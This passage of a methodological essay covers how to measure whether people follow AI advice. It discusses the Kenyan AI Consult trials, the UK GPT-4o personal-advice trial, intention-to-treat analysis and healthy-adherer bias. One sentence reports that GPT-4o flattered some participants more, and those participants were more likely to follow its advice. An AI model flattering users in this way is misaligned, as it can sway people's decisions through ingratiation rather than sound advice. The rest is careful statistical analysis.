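Record review avoids faulty memories, but it can miss actions that went unrecorded and count recorded actions that never happened. By the end of the Kenyan study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, so some of their apparent adherence may have reflected better documentation. Reviewers also disagree. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained a treatment error, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

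Clicks are easy to count, but they may have little to do with whether clinicians act on advice. Clinicians in Korom and colleagues' study rated 12.5% of AI Consult's responses and gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of those. Yet the share of visits with unresolved serious warnings never fell much below a fifth. Clinicians also had to acknowledge each serious warning before they could continue, so an acknowledgement shows at most that they saw it.

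A language model can read far more transcripts than people can. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the conditions that came up in each conversation. But a transcript usually ends before the person has done anything, and a model may mistake "I'll go to the doctor" for a visit. Its errors may also favour the advice if a similar model wrote it. In the Kenyan study, GPT-4.1 found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest the difference could be because AI Consult, which runs on a related model, had already assessed the same notes.

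Such errors distort the estimated effect of following advice by an amount that depends on who makes them. Suppose 1,000 people receive advice, 500 follow it, and followers and non-followers are otherwise alike, which they rarely are in practice. Following the advice raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%, so the true effect is 20 percentage points.

| How the log records adherence | Recovery among recorded followers | Recovery among recorded non-followers | Apparent effect (points) |
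|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 20 |
| 100 random followers and 100 random non-followers are swapped | 280 of 500 (56%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 12 |
| 100 random non-followers claim to have followed | 340 of 600 (57%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 17 |
| 100 non-followers who recovered claim to have followed | 400 of 600 (67%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 42 |

Random errors make the effect look smaller, but errors related to the outcome can make it look much larger. In the last two rows, the same number of people make a false claim, but the apparent effect is 17 points in one and 42 in the other. Researchers who rely on self-report can reduce outcome-related errors by asking about adherence before people know their outcomes.

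### Unresolved warnings at Penda Health

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network that built AI Consult, needed an adherence measure that did not depend on what clinicians said. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool marks each part of a visit green, yellow or red. After a red warning, the clinician can change the decision or leave it. If the clinician changes it, the tool checks again, and the warning usually clears if the change fixed the problem.

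Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check on any part of it was red. Korom and colleagues point out that the clinician in such a visit may not have seen the warning, may not have read it, or may have decided against it. The measure therefore combines failures at several of the steps in following advice.

For clinicians without access, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen. These records show how often clinicians resolve problems without being prompted, which gives a baseline for how often their actions match the advice by coincidence. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the visible warnings were changing very little.

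Penda responded with coaching. Clinicians who used the tool well advised their colleagues, managers explained its strengths and limits, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

In the first month, physicians who reviewed the notes found 4.3% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%). After coaching began, they found 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%). The reduction in diagnostic errors also grew, from 6.4% to 16.0%, but the reduction in errors in choosing tests did not.

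This fits the idea that the advice was good all along but clinicians had to start acting on it. But Penda did not randomise the coaching, and it had also made the tool faster and revised its prompts during the first month. Clinicians who knew Penda was tracking their warnings could have cleared some by rewording their notes, and the reviewing physicians saw only the notes. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

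Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but not among the others. If a warning on Monday teaches a clinician to avoid a mistake on Tuesday, the clinician has followed the advice, but measuring adherence visit by visit misses this benefit because Tuesday's visit triggers no warning.

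### When ignoring advice is correct

Physicians found no treatment error in about 32% of the visits in which the clinician left the treatment in red. Some of these warnings may have been false alarms, and in other cases the clinician may have had a good reason to ignore the tool.

A person is justified in refusing advice when they have information that the system lacks and that makes the advice wrong for them. In Bean and colleagues' study, one participant, whose scenario was about bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache but didn't mention that it had come on suddenly. The model recommended lying down in a dark room. Another participant, who mentioned the sudden onset, received the correct advice to seek emergency care. The first participant's scenario included the sudden onset, so they would have been right to ignore the model. A grader that saw only the conversation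 would also have lacked that fact.

Higher adherence is not always better, because some refusals are justified. Suppose a piece of advice raises the chance of recovery by 10 points for 80 people in 100 and lowers it by 20 points for the other 20, who have a condition that isn't in the system's data. If all 100 follow the advice, it produces 8 extra recoveries and prevents 4, a net gain of 4. If the 20 with the condition refuse, the gain is 8. If 20 people chosen at random refuse, the gain averages 3.2. Adherence is 80% in both of the last two cases, but the gain is two and a half times as large when the people who refuse are those the advice would harm.

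People can be sure they are right to refuse advice and still be wrong. One explanation for why people give advice too little weight, described in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that they know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. Independent reviewers can help judge a refusal, but only if they know what the person knew. The physicians who reviewed Penda's visits could have mistaken a justified refusal for an error if the clinician had not written down the reason. It would help to ask people for their reason when they refuse, before the outcome is known, and show it to the reviewers.

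### What reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines for AI trials only partly cover adherence. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. None of them requires an adherence rate. The closest, item 5(vi), requires researchers to explain how the AI's outputs contributed to decisions, and the accompanying explanation adds that they should report any departure from the decision process set out in the protocol. The standard checklist already requires the number of participants who received the intended treatment, but that number can include people who received advice and ignored it.

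DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for small, early studies, goes further. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, and Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) reprint its checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* Under the checklist, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether the recommendations changed their minds. Reasons for departing help to identify justified refusals, and changes of mind help to distinguish compliance from coincidental agreement. But perhaps few studies provide this information. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed six studies and found that only two assessed agreement between users and the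 system.

Reporting is weakest for advice to the public. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 trial reports and found that 51.5% of those to which item 5(vi) applied reported it fully. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians did so, compared with 6 of 38 on tools for patients and other laypeople. These figures do not show how many trials measured adherence, because a report could state how many people followed the advice and still fall short on this item, for example by not describing the instructions for interpreting the AI's output.

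## The effect of giving advice: intention to treat

Measuring adherence is hard, but an analyst can estimate one effect of randomised advice without measuring it at all. This is the effect of giving the advice: the change in outcome that delivering it causes, whether or not anyone follows it. Trialists call it the intention-to-treat effect, because they compare people by the treatment researchers meant them to have, whatever they went on to do. As Hernán and Hernández-Díaz (2011), in *Beyond the intention to treat in comparative effectiveness research*, observe, it is the main analysis in many randomised trials and sometimes the only one. For advice $a$, compared with no advice, the effect is

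$$\text{ITT}(a) = E[Y(a)] - E[Y(\text{none})].$$

If advice is assigned at random, the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of giving it. In the invented insomnia trial, giving advice A raises the recovery rate by 6 points and giving advice B raises it by 7. The analyst needs only the three groups' recovery rates, not a record of who followed the sleep programme or gave up coffee.

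### Why people's choices don't spoil the comparison

The coin toss balances the groups before anyone decides what to do. Some people who receive advice A will give up after three days, but the group without advice contains about as many people who would have done the same had they received it.

This protection holds only if the analyst keeps everyone in their original group. *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments* cites the American Statistical Association's definition of intention to treat, under which the analysis includes every randomised patient, even those who took a different treatment or withdrew.

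*Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* illustrates the rule with a useless operation. Researchers assign 100 patients to surgery and 100 to a control group, and 30 die in each group. But 15 of the deaths in the surgery group happen before the patient reaches the operating theatre. If the analyst leaves those 15 patients out, 15 of the remaining 85 die, or 18%, compared with 30% of the control group. The operation then seems to save lives, but only because the analyst removed patients who died early from the surgery group and not from the control group.

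Missing outcomes can distort the result in a similar way. Leroy, Frongillo and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions*, warn that people who engage with a programme may also be more willing to stay in the study. Suppose half of the people who ignore advice A stop answering the researcher's calls, while everyone else stays in touch. Of every 100 people given advice A, 60 remain and 29 of them have recovered, which is 48%. Advice A now seems to add 12 points, twice its true effect, even though the people who dropped out were no sicker than the others who ignored the advice.

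Leroy and colleagues therefore recommend collecting outcomes from everyone, however little they engage. For a chatbot, that includes people who closed the window halfway through the reply.

### How noncompliance dilutes the effect

The size of the intention-to-treat effect depends on how many people act. Under the exclusion restriction, advice changes nothing for people who ignore it, so their $Y(a)$ equals their $Y(\text{none})$. If nobody would take the action without advice, the whole effect comes from followers:

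$$\text{ITT}(a) = p(a)\,\tau(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people who follow the advice and $\tau(a)$ is their average gain. For advice A this is 20% of 30 points, or 6. For advice B it is 70% of 10 points, or 7.

When some people would take the action even without advice, $p$ becomes the share who take it with advice minus the share who take it without.

The randomised comparison doesn't require the exclusion restriction. Suppose advice A makes people who ignore it worry about their sleep, which lowers their chance of recovery by 2 percentage points. Since 80 of every 100 people ignore it, the effect of giving A falls from 6 points to 4.4. A trial would still estimate that effect correctly, but the effect would no longer equal 20% of the benefit of the sleep programme.

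Followers may also gain more or less than other people would. David McKenzie, an economist, works through this in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. If $\mu$ is the average gain that everyone would get from acting, the effect of giving the advice is

$$\text{ITT} = p\,\mu + \text{Cov}(\text{following}, \text{gain}).$$

The covariance is positive when the people who stand to gain most are more likely to act. In the earlier example, the advice would harm 20 people in 100. The effect is 3.2 points if 20 people chosen at random refuse the advice, and 8 points if the 20 it would harm refuse it. The covariance accounts for the extra 4.8 points. It can also be negative, as in McKenzie's example of badly managed firms, which may not know that they are badly managed and so may not sign up for help.

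Dilution can be large in real trials. Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues (2026), in *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials*, reanalysed seven trials of depression treatments and found that an average of 73% of patients adhered. In one trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, 61% adhered. Assigning patients to therapy in that trial lowered their depression scores by 7.0 points, while the estimated effect among those who would adhere was 11.4 points. The 11.4-point estimate assumes that assignment had no effect on the other patients, so it illustrates dilution but does not test the formula.

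A small effect is not always a large effect diluted by noncompliance, though. Another of the seven trials promoted physical activity, which is closer to everyday advice, and 57% of patients adhered. Depression scores fell by only 0.5 points more than in the control group. The estimated effect for people who would adhere was still small, at 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 points better to 3.3 points worse.

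### The cost in sample size

A diluted effect is much harder to detect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{(p\,\tau)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a test at the 5% level. Since $p$ is squared, the required sample grows by a factor of $1/p^2$ as adherence falls. If 20% of people follow the advice, the trial needs 25 times as many people as it would with full adherence.

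The same rule appears in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. McKenzie gives more examples in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*. A trial needs 4 times as many people as with full take-up if half of them take up the programme, 100 times as many if a tenth do, and 400 times as many if a twentieth do. In one of his own experiments, on financial education, take-up was 0.8%, which makes the factor about 15,600.

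The rule assumes that people who follow the advice gain as much from it as anyone else would. If the people who stand to gain most are more likely to act, the trial loses less statistical power. In McKenzie's simulation, a trial with a 99.7% chance of detecting an effect when everyone takes up the programme has only a 64.7% chance when half do. If that half are exactly the people who gain most, the chance is 90.4%.

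For the insomnia trial, the approximate numbers of people needed per group are:

| Comparison | If everyone followed the advice | With actual adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice A with no advice | 40 | 1,030 |
| Advice B with no advice | 380 | 760 |
| Advice A with advice B | 93 | 38,000 |

With full adherence, advice A would be much easier to test than advice B because the sleep programme does more good, but with actual adherence it is harder to test. The $1/p^2$ rule does not cover the last row, where the two pieces of advice have different adherence rates and the quantity to detect is $p(A)\tau(A) - p(B)\tau(B)$. That difference is 20 points in A's favour with full adherence, but 1 point in B's favour with actual adherence. A larger trial of this comparison would make the analyst surer that B did better, but could not recover the grader's ranking of the two actions.

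Analysis can rarely recover the statistical power lost to noncompliance. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that doing so usually requires unverifiable assumptions about how compliers and non-compliers compare. It recommends planning for a larger sample, or checking adherence partway through and enlarging the trial if necessary.

McKenzie's other suggestions include encouraging take-up and randomising only among people who have already applied. An insomnia researcher could ask people before randomisation whether they want a demanding programme, and enrol only those who say yes. If this raised adherence to advice A from 20% to 60%, the trial would need a ninth as many people. But its result would apply only to people who volunteer for such programmes.

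### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Kenya estimated the effect of giving clinicians AI advice that they were free to ignore. The team randomised clinicians instead of patients, because clinicians would remember what they had learned from the tool when they saw patients without it. The tool, AI Consult, was on for 52 clinical officers and off for 51. The trial enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

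Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians, also unaware of the patient's group, judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate is slightly lower without the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. A likely reason is that randomising about a hundred clinicians spread the groups unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The raw comparison therefore partly reflects differences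 between clinics, which the adjustment corrects for. The 95% confidence interval corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to 1 more.

The analysis was close to intention to treat, but it left out 254 patients who had seen more than one clinician. This probably matters little because the groups lost similar numbers (130 and 124). The team also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. That imbalance is a bigger concern because each group had only about 100 treatment failures.

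The tool had a clearer effect on what clinicians wrote. Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When clinicians had the tool, the odds of an "appropriate" rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The reviewers did not know who had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

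However, better notes do not necessarily mean better care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear difference in how often patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment, but that comparison included only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient.

Agweyu and colleagues also report a "per-protocol" analysis, with the same odds ratio of 0.77. The protocol concerned which clinicians had access to the tool, so a clinician who had AI Consult and ignored every alert still counted as following the protocol. The analysis removed 33 visits, all from the control group. The matching odds ratio therefore doesn't show that low adherence made no difference.

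### Why patients did no better

The trial's designers hoped treatment failures would halve, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as their sample-size calculation assumed. The effect they assumed was optimistic. With the other assumptions unchanged, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, roughly the trial's best estimate, would have required about 36,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, puts the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

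Leroy and colleagues advise reading a null result as evidence only against effects of the size a trial was designed to detect. On that reading, AI Consult probably did not halve treatment failures, but it may have prevented some. The result is so imprecise because failures were rare, but their rarity does not explain why any benefit was modest.

Low adherence could explain that. Of the red alerts that the expert panel reviewed, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth and ignored almost a quarter, although the panel rated most of the alerts sound. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in 28.4% of these cases, so most departures from the advice were probably unwise.

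The trial's adherence figures cover only red alerts, so they would not include cases where clinicians followed the tool's yellow advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR that during a more recent visit she followed a yellow prompt to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Incomplete adherence could have limited how many treatment failures the alerts prevented. In the earlier Penda study, 35% to 45% of visits triggered a red alert. If 40% did so in the trial, clinicians followed red-alert advice at least partly in roughly 31% of visits, and fully in roughly 8%. To halve treatment failures through red alerts alone, at least half of all failures would have had to occur in that 31%. This is possible, because the alerts are meant to flag dangerous cases, but halving failures this way would have been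 difficult.

Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that care at Penda was already good because of regular audits, peer review and feedback. If so, the tool had few mistakes to correct, and even perfect adherence would have achieved little. The panel had a low opinion of how clinicians handled red alerts, which suggests that there was room for improvement. But many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so they may recover even when the clinician makes a mistake.

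Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits, such as those of treating a baby's heart defect. Treating high blood pressure prevents harm years later, but clinicians have to diagnose it first, so the rate of new diagnoses is a partial check on whether the trial missed this benefit. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer follow-up would probably not have shown that the tool prevented much harm from high blood pressure.

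Low adherence is therefore a plausible cause of the disappointing result, but the trial can't show how much it contributed. Its main comparison estimates the product $p\tau$, which is small whether clinicians ignored valuable advice or followed advice that made little difference.

### Testing a grader with randomised logs

A chatbot's developers can log the data for the same kind of comparison. For each situation, the system drafts two replies, the grader scores both, and a random draw decides which one the person sees. The analyst then compares the outcomes of people sent the higher-scored reply with those of people sent the lower-scored one, whether or not they followed it. Because the draw does not depend on who is willing to act, it removes the bias that made the grader look so good in the clinic with perceptive nurses.

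If higher-scored replies lead to better outcomes, choosing replies by score would help similar people who follow advice at similar rates. If they lead to worse outcomes, choosing by score would do harm, even if the grader ranked the recommended actions correctly. People disagree about whether that should count against the grader.

Developers more often randomise whole versions of a model, giving some users the old version and others the new one. This shows which version is better to release but is a weak test of the grader, because each experiment yields only one difference in scores to compare with one difference in outcomes. Testing the grader this way takes many such experiments, like the headline tests that Schultzberg analysed.

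Comparing two versions dilutes the effect further, because they often give the same advice. Suppose their advice differs in 30% of conversations and half of users follow it. The choice of version then changes behaviour in at most 15% of conversations, so the experiment needs about 44 times as many conversations as it would if the advice always differed and everyone followed it.

The developers can recover some of this loss without breaking the randomisation. They can run both versions on each user's opening message, show only one reply, and analyse only the cases in which the two replies differ. Whether the replies differ does not depend on which one the user saw, so the groups remain comparable. The experiment would then need about 13 times as many conversations, rather than 44 times as many. This works only for the opening message, because users' later messages depend on the reply they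 received.

Randomising users is usually safer than randomising individual messages, since advice from Monday can still affect what someone does on Tuesday. It requires a larger sample, because several conversations with one person provide less information than the same number with different people. In an example from J-PAL, with 50 observations per group and a correlation of 0.07 within groups, the required sample is about four times as large.

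Even a well-randomised log can't be used to estimate the value of an action that nobody takes. In that case $p$ is zero, so under the exclusion restriction the effect of giving the advice is also zero, whether the action would cure people or harm them. The data are equally consistent with a grader that scores the advice 9 out of 10 and one that scores it 1. For advice that the system never sent, the log has no outcomes at all.

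*Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* warns that intention-to-treat results can misdirect later research. If a chatbot offered the sleep programme only to people who would ignore it, the advice would not change their recovery rate. The developers might then abandon a programme that raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points for anyone who does it.

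## Why followers and non-followers cannot simply be compared

A programme that hardly anyone follows looks worthless under intention to treat, so analysts may want to separate the people who followed the advice from those who ignored it. The simplest way is an as-treated comparison, which takes everyone who received a piece of advice and compares the average outcome of those who followed it with that of those who did not. This requires only a log that records adherence. It also seems to show whether the recommended action works, which is what a grader's defender wants to know.

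Comparing followers with non-followers doesn't show what effect the advice had, because people choose whether to follow it, and those who do might have done better or worse than the others anyway.

### The comparison in the insomnia trial

In the invented insomnia trial, an as-treated comparison gives these results for every 100 people who receive each piece of advice:

| Advice | Followers who recover | Non-followers who recover | Apparent effect (points) | True effect (points) |
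|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sleep programme) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 26 of 80 (32.5%) | 47.5 | 30 |
| B (less caffeine) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 32.9 | 10 |

The extra 17.5 points for advice A are a head start. Without any advice, 50% of the people who follow A would have recovered, compared with 32.5% of the people who ignore it. For advice B the head start is 22.9 points, more than twice the benefit of cutting down on caffeine. If advice has no effect on people who ignore it, the as-treated gap for any advice $a$ is

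$$\tau(a) + \big(E[Y(\text{none}) \mid D(a)=1] - E[Y(\text{none}) \mid D(a)=0]\big),$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the average gain among followers and the bracket is their head start. A larger log would not help. With a million patients, the analyst would still get 47.5 points for advice A, only with a very narrow confidence interval.

Harmful advice can even look helpful if the people who follow it were already more likely to recover. Suppose some other advice, as demanding as A, lowered the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points for the 20 people willing to follow it. Their recovery rate would fall from 50% to 35%, but the advice would still look mildly helpful because the rate among people who ignored it would be 32.5%.

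Followers can also have worse prospects than non-followers to begin with, because some people try a demanding programme only when their insomnia has become unbearable. Suppose A's followers had a 20% chance of recovering unaided and everyone else had a 40% chance. If the programme still added 30 points, 50% of followers would recover, only 10 points more than everyone else. An analyst who suspects bias therefore can't assume that the true effect is smaller than the apparent one.

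The outcome can also affect adherence, which changes the gap in recovery rates between followers and non-followers even when the programme's effect stays the same. Suppose 5 of the 16 followers who recover on advice A stop the programme early because they are sleeping well again, and are recorded as non-followers. The gap shrinks from 47.5 points to about 37. If instead 3 of the 4 followers who don't recover give up in frustration, the gap grows to about 63.

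### Testing a grader only on advice that people followed

A developer might try to avoid the problem by keeping only the cases in which people followed the advice, then checking whether higher-scored advice led to better outcomes among them. This test never compares followers with non-followers, so the head start seems to disappear.

But whether people follow advice depends on what it tells them to do. The coin toss gave the A and B groups the same mix of people, but dropping the non-followers leaves 20 of every 100 people in the A group and 70 of every 100 in the B group, including 50 who would never have done the sleep programme. The recovery rate is 27.1 percentage points higher among A's followers than among B's. The true difference between the two actions is 20 points. The other 7.1 points arise because A's followers would have recovered more often without advice (50% against 42.9%).

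In that example, the error only overstates the performance of a grader that had ranked the actions correctly, but it can also make a bad grader look good. Suppose advice C is as demanding as A and the same 20 people follow it, but it raises their chance of recovery by only 5 points. Among followers, 55% of those given C recover, compared with 52.9% of those given B, so a grader that scored C above B would pass the test. Yet C's action raises the chance of recovery by half as much as B's, and giving C to 100 people produces 1 extra recovery, compared with 7 for B.

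When people who are willing to follow advice have better prospects, this kind of test favours graders that prefer demanding advice. As advice gets harder to follow, fewer people follow it, and those who do tend increasingly to be people who would have done well anyway. The test also ignores everyone who did not follow the advice, so it does not penalise impractical advice.

Joseph Bell faced this problem in a whooping cough vaccine trial he reported in 1941. Families could refuse the vaccine or get another one elsewhere. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reprints his explanation of why he compared the groups as he had first selected them. He knew of no way to limit the comparison to children who had actually received the vaccine and children who had not without destroying the randomness of the selection. He thought that comparing those children directly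 might be useful later, but only with enough data to make the two groups alike in whatever influences the disease.

### Patients who took their placebo

The classic demonstration of this bias comes from the Coronary Drug Project, which recruited 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of five drugs or a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, alters the fats in the blood. Over five years, 18.2% of the men assigned to clofibrate died, compared with 19.4% of those assigned to the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

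However, only 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. Someone who believed in the drug could have argued that it worked when patients took it.

In 1980 the investigators made the same comparison among men on the placebo. Of the 1,813 who had taken at least 80% of their capsules, 15.1% died. Of the 882 who had taken less, 28.2% died. The capsules contained no drug, so the men must have differed in other ways. The James Lind Library commentary describes the same pattern in a trial of aspirin after a heart attack:

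| Trial and group | Deaths with good adherence | Deaths with poor adherence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project, clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 |
| Coronary Drug Project, placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 |
| Aspirin trial, aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% | 15.8 |
| Aspirin trial, placebo | 5.1% | 22.0% | 16.9 |

This is called healthy-adherer bias. People who take their medicine as directed tend to be healthier, or to look after themselves better in other ways, so whatever they take appears to help them. A 2006 meta-analysis, which did not include either of these trials, found that good adherence was associated with 44% lower odds of death for placebos and 45% lower odds for real drugs. Good adherence to drugs that turned out to be harmful was associated with higher odds of death, so a serious enough harm can be visible despite the bias. But that estimate was very imprecise,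 with an odds ratio of 2.90 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 8.11.

Conscientiousness explains only part of the difference between followers and non-followers. Before enrolling men, the Coronary Drug Project gave every candidate placebo capsules for two months and excluded those who took less than 80% of them. The men who later stopped taking their capsules had therefore shown that they could keep to the routine, and many may have stopped because they were getting sicker.

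A reanalysis of the original data supports this. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, point out that the 1980 analysis recorded adherence as zero whenever a man missed a visit. Men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of men who had attended it. The rule therefore classified some dying men as non-adherers regardless of whether they had taken their capsules.

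Murray and Hernán assumed instead that a man who missed a visit was taking his capsules as regularly as at the last visit he attended, and they dropped 217 men who had missed several visits in a row. These changes reduced the unadjusted gap between the placebo groups from 14.3 points, in their replication of the old method, to 11.0. Adjusting for 39 characteristics recorded at the start reduced it to 7.0, and also adjusting for what happened to the men during the trial reduced it to 2.5 (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Heart failure, angina and smoking were among the factors associated with poor adherence.

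The rule for missed visits mattered a great deal. With the 1980 rule restored, the same full adjustment left a gap of 7.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Developers could make the same mistake with chatbot logs. If they record that a user who stops replying ignored the advice, the non-followers may include people whose lives got worse and who were too ill or unhappy to reply.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, repeated the analysis with methods that account for when each man died, and obtained adjusted gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points. They regard this as confirmation, but it is fairly weak because the confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of the estimates, and even the unadjusted gaps in their analysis could have been due to chance.

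People still disagree about what to learn from the 1980 result. The 2009 James Lind Library commentary concludes that there is no established way to adjust for the differences between good and poor adherers, and that intention to treat remains the safest analysis. Murray and Hernán think the result discouraged useful work on the effect of following treatment, and that good records can remove most of the bias. They are probably right about this trial, but its staff saw the men every four months for five years, and the reanalysts knew the correct answer for a placebo was zero. Someone analysing a log of advice rarely has records like that, and doesn't know the answer in advance.

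### Followers in the UK trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice from GPT-4o allows a similar check, with its hobby group serving roughly as the placebo group.

All participants first completed questionnaires about their mood and circumstances, and chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Luettgau and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight discussed the chosen topic and differed in how strongly the instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether GPT-4o could see what participants had said about themselves. The ninth discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, and there was no sign that dropout differed between groups.

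The randomised comparison showed no benefit from personal advice. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on the study's well-being scale. By the follow-up they were 0.02 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. The advice also had no visible effect on serious deterioration, as roughly 6–8% of people in each group developed markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

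An as-treated comparison makes the chatbot's personal advice look much better, but it makes hobby tips look better still. The 75.6% who said they had followed personal advice improved by 0.11 more than those who said they had not (95% interval 0.06 to 0.15), while the 59.5% who said they had followed a hobby tip improved by 0.17 more than the rest of their group (0.06 to 0.28). If followers would have improved more than non-followers anyway, and by the same amount in both groups, subtracting the hobby gap from the personal-advice gap leaves the extra benefit of following personal advice over following a hobby tip. The result is −0.06, and the two intervals overlap, so these data give no reason to think that the true figure is positive.

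Unlike a placebo pill, hobby tips may well make people happier, for example by getting them to join a choir or go for more walks. If both gaps between followers and non-followers were real effects of following, personal advice would have raised average well-being by about 0.08 (75.6% of 0.11) and hobby tips by about 0.10 (59.5% of 0.17). The groups would then have ended up 0.02 apart, which is what the trial found. The lack of a lasting difference between the groups therefore doesn't prove that following advice has no effect. A comparison group that had no conversation with a chatbot would have helped to show whether it does.

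The timing of the gaps is better evidence that followers had a head start. Participants answered the well-being questions again right after the conversation, and those who would later report following the advice had already improved more than the others, by 0.05 in the personal-advice groups and 0.13 in the hobby group. On these estimates, nearly half of the eventual gap in the personal-advice groups, and about three quarters in the hobby group, existed before most people could have acted on the advice. Perhaps a good conversation improved people's mood and also made them readier to act. Whatever the reason, what they did in the following weeks can't have caused the part of the gap that was already there.

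The rest of the gap might be an effect of following the advice, but participants reported both their own adherence and their own well-being in the same session. Luettgau and colleagues warn that some may have reported following advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

Asking people directly whether the advice helped doesn't solve this problem. At follow-up, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better. Followers gave ratings about one point higher than non-followers for both personal advice (1.00) and hobby tips (0.98). A developer who collected testimonials from followers would therefore find both kinds of advice equally helpful.

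Followers differed from other participants in ways the trial could measure and an analyst could adjust for. Religious believers, younger people, experienced chatbot users and people whom GPT-4o had flattered more were more likely to follow personal advice. People with moderately severe problems were also more likely to follow it, although 62% of those with the most severe problems still said they had. Readiness to change one's life is much harder to record, and Luettgau and colleagues suspect that it drives both adherence and improvement.

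The benefit of letting GPT-4o see people's personal details is not good evidence that following its advice helped. With this feature, 77.7% of people followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and average well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher. People were assigned to the feature at random, so neither difference reflects how well they were doing beforehand. But the feature added only about 4 followers per 100 people. To account for the whole increase in well-being, each of them would have had to gain about 1.2 points, which is eleven times the gap between followers and non-followers. The personal details probably helped mostly in some other way, perhaps by improving the advice for people who would have followed it anyway.

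### Clinicians who answered the sepsis alert

The same bias can arise when a clinician follows the advice but the outcome is the patient's. TREWS, the sepsis alert described earlier, monitored 590,736 patients. Its evaluators focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before antibiotic treatment began.

After adjustment for how patients presented and how ill they were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Sepsis can kill quickly and antibiotics treat it, so prompt confirmation quite plausibly saved lives.

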